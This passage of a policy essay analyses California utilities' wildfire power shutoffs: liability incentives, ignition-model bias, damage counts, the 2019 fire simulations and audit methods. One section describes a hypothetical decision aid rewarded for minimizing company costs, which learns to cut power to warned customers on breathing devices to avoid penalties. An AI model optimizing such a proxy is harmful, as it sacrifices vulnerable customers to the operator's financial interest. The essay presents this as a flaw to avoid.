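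The evidence is mixed on which pressure prevails. PG&E greatly expanded its shutoffs in 2019, the year it entered bankruptcy over fire claims, and the CPUC found that all three large utilities had largely failed to weigh the harm to customers. We would expect this if utilities put their own financial losses first. But the Camp Fire had just killed 85 people, and that alone would have given a careful officer enough reason to cut power more often.

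Other evidence suggests that fire liability alone does not determine whether a utility shuts off power. PG&E cut off nobody in 2022, although inverse condemnation still applied. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power faces the same doctrine but rejected shutoffs. SCE left its transmission lines on near Altadena in January 2025, even though it could owe billions for a fire.

A stronger test would compare similar power lines under different liability rules. Dickie (2026) reports in *Wildfire Lawsuits Against Utilities Fuel a Debate Over Who Should Pay* that several western states are considering protections for utilities. If only some adopt them, researchers could check whether utilities in those states begin to cut power less often in the same weather.

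### A model trained to minimize company costs

If a utility trained a decision aid to minimize its own costs, the reward might be:

reward = −(fire damage the company pays for) − (lost revenue) − (penalties)

The aid would learn the low thresholds in the table and which harms the company can ignore. Suppose two circuits have the same fire risk and the aid can keep only one on. North has 50 customers who depend on breathing devices and have no backup power, but all of them received a warning. South has 20 customers with no medical needs, and none of them received a warning. At $3,000 per missed warning, cutting South costs the company $60,000 in penalties. Cutting North costs it about $160 in lost sales, so the aid cuts North.

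A cap on liability would also distort how the aid compares fires. Once a fire is large enough for the company to owe the full $4.3 billion, further damage costs the company nothing. If both fires reached the cap, the aid would treat one that destroyed four towns as no worse than one that destroyed a single town.

Liability can bias a model without anyone intending it. A model that imitates past decisions would copy any effect liability had on them, and a developer might include penalties in the reward because their amounts are easy to find. The safer design is an objective that counts the full harms of fires and outages, whoever pays for them, and leaves out legal costs. Liability would still put pressure on the company's officers, but its effect would be easier to see when they departed from the model's recommendation.

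### An objective function as evidence

A decision aid can log its weights, its estimates and its recommendation for every circuit. After a fire, that log could help either side in court:

| Case | How the log could help the people suing | How it could help the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fire after the power stayed on | The aid recommended a shutoff, or gave burned homes too little weight | The estimated fire risk was low and the expected outage harm was greater |
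| Harm from a shutoff | The objective gave no weight to outages, although the CPUC requires utilities to consider them | The company used reasonable weights and the expected fire loss was greater |

The log would make little difference to a claim for burned property under inverse condemnation, since the company owes that money whether or not it was at fault. It would matter for negligence, punitive damages and the CPUC's prudence test. In a shutoff case, it could support customers who claim that the utility broke the CPUC's rules, a kind of suit that *Gantner* left open. Courts have not yet had to decide how much weight to give such a log.

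The prospect of a lawsuit could also make officers more likely to follow the aid when it recommends a shutoff than when it recommends leaving the power on, even if it is equally accurate in both cases. If an officer rejects a recommendation to cut power and a fire follows, the record of that decision is damaging. Cutting power against the aid's recommendation carries much less risk, because customers have so little chance of recovering their losses.

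A company might respond by keeping no log or describing its weights vaguely. That is also risky, because the lack of workpapers from 2019 helped persuade the CPUC that the utilities had not weighed the harms. If a rule required every utility to keep the same records, no company could gain an advantage by keeping fewer.

### The 2026 fight over fire liability

In August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to limit what utilities pay to fire victims and their attorneys (Austin, 2026, *Newsom returns to a defining California fight*). His plan would also have stopped insurers from recovering their payouts from utilities, according to *Wildfire Survivors Push Back Against Newsom-Led Utility Bailout* (Baratta, 2026), which criticizes the plan. Newsom argued that liability raises prices by leaving utilities unable to invest in the grid.

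The utilities supported limits on fire claims. SCE's parent company also wants a permanent cap on what shareholders owe, which would still apply if the wildfire fund ran out. PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, said the company's credit rating "is a major issue that must be ..." (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*). A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, and customers pay much of that cost.

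Fire survivors, consumer groups, local governments, trial lawyers and insurers opposed the governor's plan. One survivors' group, Every Fire Survivor's Network, disputed his argument and proposed an alternative. The plan failed, and a separate wildfire bill ended the session without a vote. PG&E then postponed $2 billion of investment. In September, the head of SCE's parent company still thought a special session was possible before year's end.

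None of these positions was mainly about shutoffs, but each would affect them. In the invented example, the company's threshold starts at 1 in 6,700 if it pays for the whole fire:

| Change | Effect on the company's threshold |
|---|---|
| Keep full fire liability | None: 1 in 6,700 |
| Reduce victims' claims by 30% | Rises to 1 in 4,700 |
| Stop insurers from recovering the 60% of losses they paid | Rises to 1 in 2,700 |
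| Cap shareholders' liability at $4.3 billion | None for this $400 million fire; a larger fire would give less reason to cut power |
| Pay each customer $250 per shutoff | Rises to 1 in 1,300 |

The 30 and 60 percent figures are invented. Limiting attorneys' fees would probably have a smaller effect, because it would work mainly by discouraging some victims from suing.

If insurers couldn't recover their payouts from the utility, a fire in a well-insured neighborhood would cost the utility less than the same fire where few people had insurance. A model trained on the utility's costs could then give the insured neighborhood less protection.

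Neither the governor's plan nor the cap that SCE's parent wants includes the last row of the table. Limiting a company's fire liability gives it less reason to cut power, but also less reason to maintain its lines. Making the company compensate customers for outages discourages weakly justified shutoffs and still leaves it facing the full cost of a fire. The company could then save money by making its lines safe enough to leave on, which is the incentive Gantner's lawsuit was meant to create.

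## How would wrong weights show up?

Under current reporting, wrong weights would probably go unnoticed. People can see when a line left on starts a fire, but not whether a shutoff was needless. The utilities' evidence that shutoffs prevent fires is mainly damage found on lines that were shut off, which shows that a spark was possible. Their records contain several warning signs of wrong weights, though most of these could also appear when the weights are right. A few additional figures would let an outsider tell which is the case.

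### The missing comparison

Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | The live line would start a fire | The live line would not start a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | A fire, which everyone sees | No fire, and an avoided outage that nobody measures |
| Power off | A prevented fire that nobody sees | A needless outage |

An observer can't tell the two outcomes in the bottom row apart, so an officer can learn from a wrong decision to leave the power on but not from a wrong decision to cut it. Complaints discourage shutoffs, but customers complain whether or not the shutoff prevented a fire.

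A model that learns from these records has the same problem. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the CPUC* (2021) describes an ignition model built from 13 smaller ones, each trained on one year from 2008 to 2020, with recent years counting more. Those are also the years when PG&E cut power in the strongest winds.

Suppose a circuit has had 100 hours of gusts above 50 miles per hour. The power was on for the first 40, with two failures. It was off for the other 60, after which crews found six damaged spots. The estimated failure rate depends on how the analyst treats those 60 hours:

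| Treatment of the hours without power | Calculation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2 / 40 | 5% |
| Count them as hours without a failure | 2 / 100 | 2% |
| Count each damaged spot as a failure | 8 / 100 | 8% |

Suppose the utility replaced the wire after the first 40 hours, and the true rate fell to 1 percent. Under the first treatment, the estimate stays at 5 percent because the utility keeps cutting the power and never collects the data from powered hours that would correct it. The third treatment pushes the estimate higher still, while the second would lead the model to rate strong wind as harmless. PG&E trains its current outage model on "all hours since 2008," but that description doesn't specify how it handles the hours when a line was off.

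### What damage on dead lines can show

Utilities cite the damage that crews find before the power returns as evidence that the shutoff was necessary. These are the counts from six shutoffs:

| Shutoff | Customers cut | Local circuits cut | Damage and hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E, October 2021 | 23,504 | 95 | 8 |
| SCE, January 2025 | 363,196 | 373 | 72 |
| PG&E, June 2025 | 16,223 | 60 | 3 |
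| PG&E, May 2026 | 4,583 | 31 | 4 |
| PG&E, July 2026 | 5,186 | 16 | 0 |
| SCE, July 2026 | 453 | 3 | 0 |

A long patrol finds more damage than a short one, so raw damage counts are a poor measure of how dangerous the wind was. PG&E's crews found about one problem per 300 miles of line in October 2021, when gusts reached 102 miles per hour, and found problems at a similar rate in May 2026, when gusts reached 73.

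Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2025) called it "almost certain" that the January shutoffs had prevented multiple fires. Whether the 72 finds support this depends on the chance that each would have started a fire. Assuming the cases were independent, the probability of at least two fires is above 99 percent if that chance was 10 percent, but only 16 percent if it was 1 percent. Branches that struck lines and blew away before anyone found them would raise both probabilities.

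Even a certain fire is not a certain catastrophe. To get from damage to expected loss, an analyst has to multiply:

expected loss = sum over all finds of (chance of a fire × chance it grows as simulated × simulated loss)

PG&E published a simulated fire for each of its three June 2025 finds. The fires covered 81,903, 64,477 and 159 acres and reached 158, 340 and 80 buildings, 578 in all. At the $1.565 million per building implied by SCE's scores, the total loss would be about $905 million. A day without power for 16,223 customers does $67 million of harm at SCE's values. The finds therefore justify the shutoff if the product of the two chances exceeds 7.5 percent. At the lower outage prices that Warner and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.6 percent.

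The officer in charge could not have known which three spots would fail, so this calculation cannot show whether the decision was right at the time. It is more useful when applied to many shutoffs. If the utility's estimates and weights are sound, the expected losses from damage should on average exceed the harm from the outages.

### The 2019 fire simulations

The CPUC commissioned a much larger exercise of this kind, published as Technosylva's *2019 PSPS Event Wildfire Risk Analysis Report* (2021). It covers PG&E's shutoffs of October 26 to 29, 2019, which left about 941,000 customers without power for an average of 55 hours. PG&E reported 441 damaged spots that would probably have caused an arc, and Technosylva simulated fires from the 422 inside the shutoff areas.

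Each fire began where the crew had found the damage, at the hour when PG&E thought it had occurred. In some cases, Technosylva moved the start to the worst weather within 12 hours. The fires burned for 24 hours, compared with eight in the analysis that Mitchell criticized. These were the results:

| | All 422 fires | Average fire | Largest value for one fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 421,271 | 998 | 13,384 |
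| Buildings affected | 257,570 | 610 | 6,927 |
| Acres burned | 3,056,346 | 7,242 | 73,508 |

The differences between fires are more informative than the totals. The simulated fire reached fewer than 100 people in 115 cases, fewer than 10 in 35, and nobody in 16. Technosylva thought the shutoff as a whole seemed reasonable but concluded that some areas may not have been worth cutting off. This is a rare official hint that the weights may have been wrong, although Technosylva did not compare the fires with the harm of the outage because that was outside its assignment.

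The totals are far too high to represent what the shutoff prevented. Technosylva assumed that every arc would start a fire and that nobody would fight it. It also added up fires that burned the same land. For example, two of the damaged spots lay inside the area burned by the most harmful simulated fire, but the total includes all three fires. The data also contain at least one inconsistency. The summary lists the third-ranked fire at 30,076 acres, but the fire's own page lists 8,162 acres and a start date of October 9, more than two weeks before the shutoff. The CPUC's safety staff did not validate the findings.

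Real fires provide a rough check on the simulations. Technosylva counted 54 that burned inside the shutoff areas during those four days. If each had affected as many buildings as the average simulated fire, the total would have been about 33,000. By the state's count, all of California's wildfires in 2019 damaged or destroyed roughly 730. Those 54 fires therefore did at most about 2 percent of the harm that the simulations would predict. However, fires started by line damage may be worse than average, because the damage happens where and when the wind is strongest.

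That 2 percent can be compared with the break-even point, the smallest share of the simulated loss that the true expected loss could be for the shutoff to be justified. At SCE's price of $2.50 a minute, the outages did $7.8 billion of harm, and all 257,570 buildings would be worth $403 billion, so the break-even point is 1.9 percent. If half of the damaged spots would have started a fire, and those fires had behaved like the 54 real ones, the true expected loss would be about 1.1 percent of the simulated one, too low to justify the shutoff. At Warner and colleagues' prices, the break-even point is only 0.2 percent, so the same estimate would justify it. Whether PG&E's largest shutoff was justified thus depends on the price of a minute without power, which the simulations cannot supply.

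### Looking for signs of misweighting

One sign of wrong weights would be a comparison that always has the same result. The risk-benefit ratio was above one for all 82 lines that PG&E considered in June 2025, all 31 in May 2026, all 24 local circuits in July 2026 and all 11 circuits on SCE's list that month. Five circuits from SCE's January 2025 report had ratios between 40 and 378. All 153 comparisons favored a shutoff. The companies calculate the ratio only for lines that already look dangerous, which explains some of this, but a comparison that always favors a shutoff can't reveal a wrong weight.

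Frequent overrides would be another sign that the weights are wrong. PG&E's meteorologists had no reason to override the ratio in these cases because it never fell below one. Departures from the wind thresholds are more revealing. Of the same five SCE circuits, which are simply the first in alphabetical order, four lost power while sustained wind and gusts were both below their thresholds. Two of those four were also below the fire index threshold. On the Allview circuit, sustained wind was 17 miles per hour against a threshold of 31, and gusts were 41 against a threshold of 46.

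Southern California Edison normally acts when it expects the wind to reach the threshold, so the readings may have risen later. It also changed its criteria during the event because several fires were already burning and the wind limited the use of firefighting aircraft. Both conditions are good reasons to expect a worse fire, so they would justify an earlier shutoff without any change in weights. But the published table gives only the readings, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the officer revised the risk estimate, the weights or both.

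The same communities may also lose power repeatedly. Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) lists 22 circuits that had multiple shutoffs in 2025, excluding January, for a combined total of 62. The Birchim circuit had six, affecting up to 579 customers, and Doble had five, affecting two customers.

Repeated outages alone do not prove that the weights are wrong, since some canyons are windier than others. A better test is whether the company's spending matches its stated values. If each of Birchim's six outages had affected 579 customers for a day, the harm would be $14.5 million at SCE's figure of about $4,160 per customer. Covering the circuit's remaining 16.1 miles would cost about $21 million at the price SDG&E expects to pay for covered wire. SCE estimates that this work would cut the time above the wind threshold by about 70 percent, so the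 avoided harm could equal the cost in roughly two years.

On Doble, the same calculation gives about $42,000 of outage harm a year, while the wire would cost $17 million, so only fire risk could justify the work. SCE ranks such projects mainly by fire risk and then reviews the circuits with the most shutoffs once a year. It planned to finish the work on Birchim in June 2026. If a circuit like Birchim waits for years, either the company does not believe its own outage values or it does not use them when deciding how to spend money.

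A decision that reverses after a small change in an assumption deserves scrutiny too. At SCE's values, a shutoff on the Acres circuit, with a ratio of 40, needed a 2.5 percent chance of ignition to be justified. Aidan, with a ratio of 378, needed only 0.26 percent. Raising the ignition estimate from 2 to 3 percent would therefore reverse the decision on Acres but not on Aidan. A reversal is appropriate when the facts have changed. In September 2021, for example, PG&E dropped about 15,000 customers from a planned shutoff after rain lowered its fire index.

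Finally, people may suffer harms that the formula does not count. After SDG&E's 2025 shutoffs, rural school districts told the utility that repeated outages had caused serious operational problems. Water agencies and health facilities said they had too little time to prepare, and Medical Baseline customers said they could not run their devices or water systems. The ratios have no separate term for disruption at a school. Southern California Edison plans to judge its improvements by the number, size and length of shutoffs, the quality of its warnings, attendance at meetings and the handling of complaints. None of these measures would show the rise in lung disease that Wilner and colleagues found in hospital records.

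### Changed scales and changed values

A utility's thresholds can change because its model uses a new scale, because its engineers have learned something about fires, or because its managers now accept more or less risk. Only the last is a change of weights. PG&E's minimum fire conditions illustrate the difficulty:

| Condition | October 2021 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph | Above 19 mph |
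| Relative humidity | Below 30% | Below 30% |
| Moisture in small dead twigs | Below 9% | Below 9% |
| Moisture in dead branches | Below 11% | Below 12% |
| Moisture in the largest dead wood | Below 11% | No longer listed |
| Living vegetation | Grass moisture below 65%, shrub moisture below 90% | Greenness index below 0.36 |
| Chance of a large or catastrophic fire, once started | Above 0.7 | Above 0.20 |
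| Minimum area | More than 25 cells of 4 square km | More than 140 cells of 0.7 square km |

The drop from 0.7 to 0.20 looks like a dramatic move toward caution, but PG&E replaced the model in between. The 2021 version was a balanced random forest, a method that trains on roughly equal numbers of large and small fires even though large ones are rare. Its scores therefore run much higher than true probabilities. An approximate conversion is:

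true odds = odds from the score × odds that a fire in the original data became large

A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 2.33 to 1, and a true probability of 0.20 to odds of 0.25 to 1. The two thresholds represent the same level of danger if about one in ten fires in the original data became large. PG&E does not publish that share in either report, so the thresholds could be equivalent or quite different.

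The minimum area barely changed, from 100 to 98 square kilometers. PG&E loosened the moisture limit for dead branches, which is still measured on the same scale, and dropped the limit for the largest wood. On those two measures alone, it would consider shutoffs in slightly damper conditions than before. The new greenness index could offset this, because it has no fixed conversion to plant moisture.

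PG&E also extended the weather data behind its thresholds from 10 years in June 2025 to 31 years by May 2026. Weather also changes the results, even when the model and threshold stay the same. In an August 2021 letter to the regulator, PG&E (2021) explained that drought lowers its models' estimates of plant moisture, which raises the fire index. More shutoffs in a dry year may therefore not reflect a change in values.

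SCE's criteria have moved in both directions. The company borrowed its first fire index from SDG&E and began using it for shutoffs in 2019. In 2021 it recalibrated the index and raised the threshold across much of its territory. After the January 2025 fires, it made three changes:

- It revised how it lowers wind thresholds for particular risks.
- It replaced an index recalculated every ten minutes with the higher of that figure and the highest forecast over 24 hours.
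- It allowed a lower index threshold when several circuits were likely to meet the criteria together, a pattern it had found on the days of past large fires.

The second change can lead to a shutoff without altering the published threshold. With a live index of 12.4 and a forecast of 13.1, a circuit with a threshold of 13 would have kept its power under the old rule but qualifies for a shutoff under the new one. If the live index often misses real danger, the change corrects the estimate of fire risk. If it does not, the change makes the company more cautious at the same threshold.

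The effect of the 2025 threshold changes on customers is hard to isolate. Southern California Edison (SCE) had 12 shutoff events in 2020, eight in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and some of these ended without anyone losing power. The sharp rise came in 2024, so the 2025 changes cannot have caused it. SCE attributes the recent growth in shutoffs to extreme weather, better weather models and, more recently, the new thresholds, but does not say how much each contributed. Local officials complained in 2025 that they had not known about or understood the changes. That October, the CPUC's president, Alice Reynolds, wrote to SCE about the size and length of its shutoffs, its warnings and its communication of the new thresholds, and SCE responded with the action plan.

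Running the old and new criteria on the same storms separates these causes. If both select the same circuits, only the scale has changed. If the new criteria select more circuits at the same estimated fire loss and outage harm, the company has changed how it weighs one against the other.

### How reliable are the counts?

Any audit depends on records that the utilities compile themselves, and they later revise some of the basic numbers. After finding an outage missing from its January 2025 report, SDG&E raised its count of customers who lost power to 23,013, from earlier figures of 21,605 and 21,508. That count includes repeat outages for the same customers. In total, 15,103 different customers lost power, an average of about 1.5 times each in ten days. The error of about 7 percent would not change many decisions, but the missing outage would matter to anyone studying the people it affected.

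Missed warnings are common too. In October 2021, PG&E failed to warn 655 of the 23,504 customers it cut off, about 3 percent. In December 2024, a late change to SDG&E's shutoff plans left 1,048 customers without a warning, including 102 on Medical Baseline. In January 2025, SCE sent advance warnings to 712,769 customers, of whom 382,720 kept their power. Judging from the figures, about 33,000 customers, 9 percent of those who lost power, had no advance warning. SCE attributes some of these failures to changing its criteria during the event.

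SCE sends a warning once a customer has at least a 25 percent chance of meeting the shutoff criteria. This threshold weights a missed warning three times as heavily as an unnecessary one. That ratio may be too low for someone on a ventilator.

Complaints are a poor measure of how much harm a shutoff did. Fewer than ten of SDG&E's Medical Baseline customers complained about communications in 2025. That could mean nearly all of them received a clear warning, or that those who didn't rarely complained. Damage claims are no better, because customers have little chance of being paid and so little reason to file. Complaints can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had listed, but not how common it is.

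### A practical audit

An audit could begin with the lines that nearly lost power. In January 2025, SCE had 619 local circuits on its list and cut 373, leaving 246 on. If one of those had started a fire, the ignition rate would be 0.4 percent, enough to support a shutoff on Aidan but not on Acres. The wind was probably weaker on these circuits, so the rate for the ones that were cut would be higher. Pooling several years of circuits that stayed on would give the utilities their first direct evidence about ignition in near-shutoff weather, though one fire more or less would still change the estimate considerably.

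The company would next publish **sensitivity tests**. For every circuit on the list, it would state the chance of ignition, the price per minute of outage and the fire loss at which its decision would change. A reader could then see which shutoffs depend on a disputed number. These tests cannot detect a harm missing from the formula, and varying one number at a time can miss errors that occur together.

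**Replaying past storms** under other weights would show who would have been affected. SCE already has a tool that estimates what past shutoffs would have looked like with different wind thresholds. It calls the results "directional and not definitive," partly because circuits and weather stations have changed. The same approach could vary the weights. This table applies it to five circuits from July 2026, assuming a 1 percent chance of ignition except in the last column:

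| Circuit | $1.25 a minute | $2.50 a minute | $5 a minute | $2.50 a minute, 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cojo | Cut | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Painted Cave | Cut | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Concepcion | Cut | Cut | Leave on | Leave on |
| Mist | Cut | Cut | Leave on | Leave on |
| Clarinet | Leave on | Leave on | Leave on | Leave on |

The outcome depends on the price only in Concepcion and Mist, so public debate about the price could focus on places like those. But halving the chance of ignition has the same effect as doubling the price, so a replay cannot show which of the two is wrong. Any error in the fire simulation also carries over into the replay.

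**Linking outage records to ambulance calls, hospital visits and deaths** would test the harm side. With the exact address and hour of each outage, researchers could compare people who lost power with neighbors who kept it. One very large shutoff could be enough to test the death rate. The 363,196 customers cut off in January 2025 represent about 900,000 people, among whom roughly 16 would die on an ordinary day, give or take four. If everyone had lost power for a day, SCE's rate would add about one death and the New York blackout's rate about ten. Researchers could not detect one extra death against that daily variation, but they could probably detect ten. Smoke and evacuations would make January 2025 a difficult case. To study device users, researchers would need to combine many smaller shutoffs. These records would not capture lost wages, missed school or fear.

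**Logged reasons for overrides** would help separate judgments about odds from those about values. Each time officers departed from a threshold or recommendation, they would record which estimate seemed wrong and by how much. A pattern is more informative than any single entry. If officers were equally likely to depart in either direction, ten departures in a row toward cutting power would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. But officers who expect a lawsuit may write defensively, and a log cannot reveal a bias that the officer and the model share.

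Outside review mostly checks whether the reports are complete. For the CPUC's *2020 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post Event Report Review*, staff checked PG&E's reports against each requirement, noting for instance that the company had explained its use of fire models, humidity and wind. The CPUC later checked PG&E's five shutoffs of 2021 against its guidelines. In reply to the resulting notice of violation, PG&E (2023) argued over whether it could write "N/A" for the official fire-threat class of some areas. Complete reports make an audit possible, but a company can file them and still give outages far too little weight.

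A reviewer of the weights would need the underlying data, authority to rerun the calculations and a fire model from a different supplier. All three large utilities have access to the Technosylva software that produced the CPUC's 2019 analysis, so an error in it could affect both the decision and the review. Lawsuits can reveal internal records, but often only after a fire. An annual review could also examine shutoffs that nobody sued over and nights when the power stayed on. SCE has promised its first yearly assessment of the action plan by March 31, 2027, and could include a replay under different weights.
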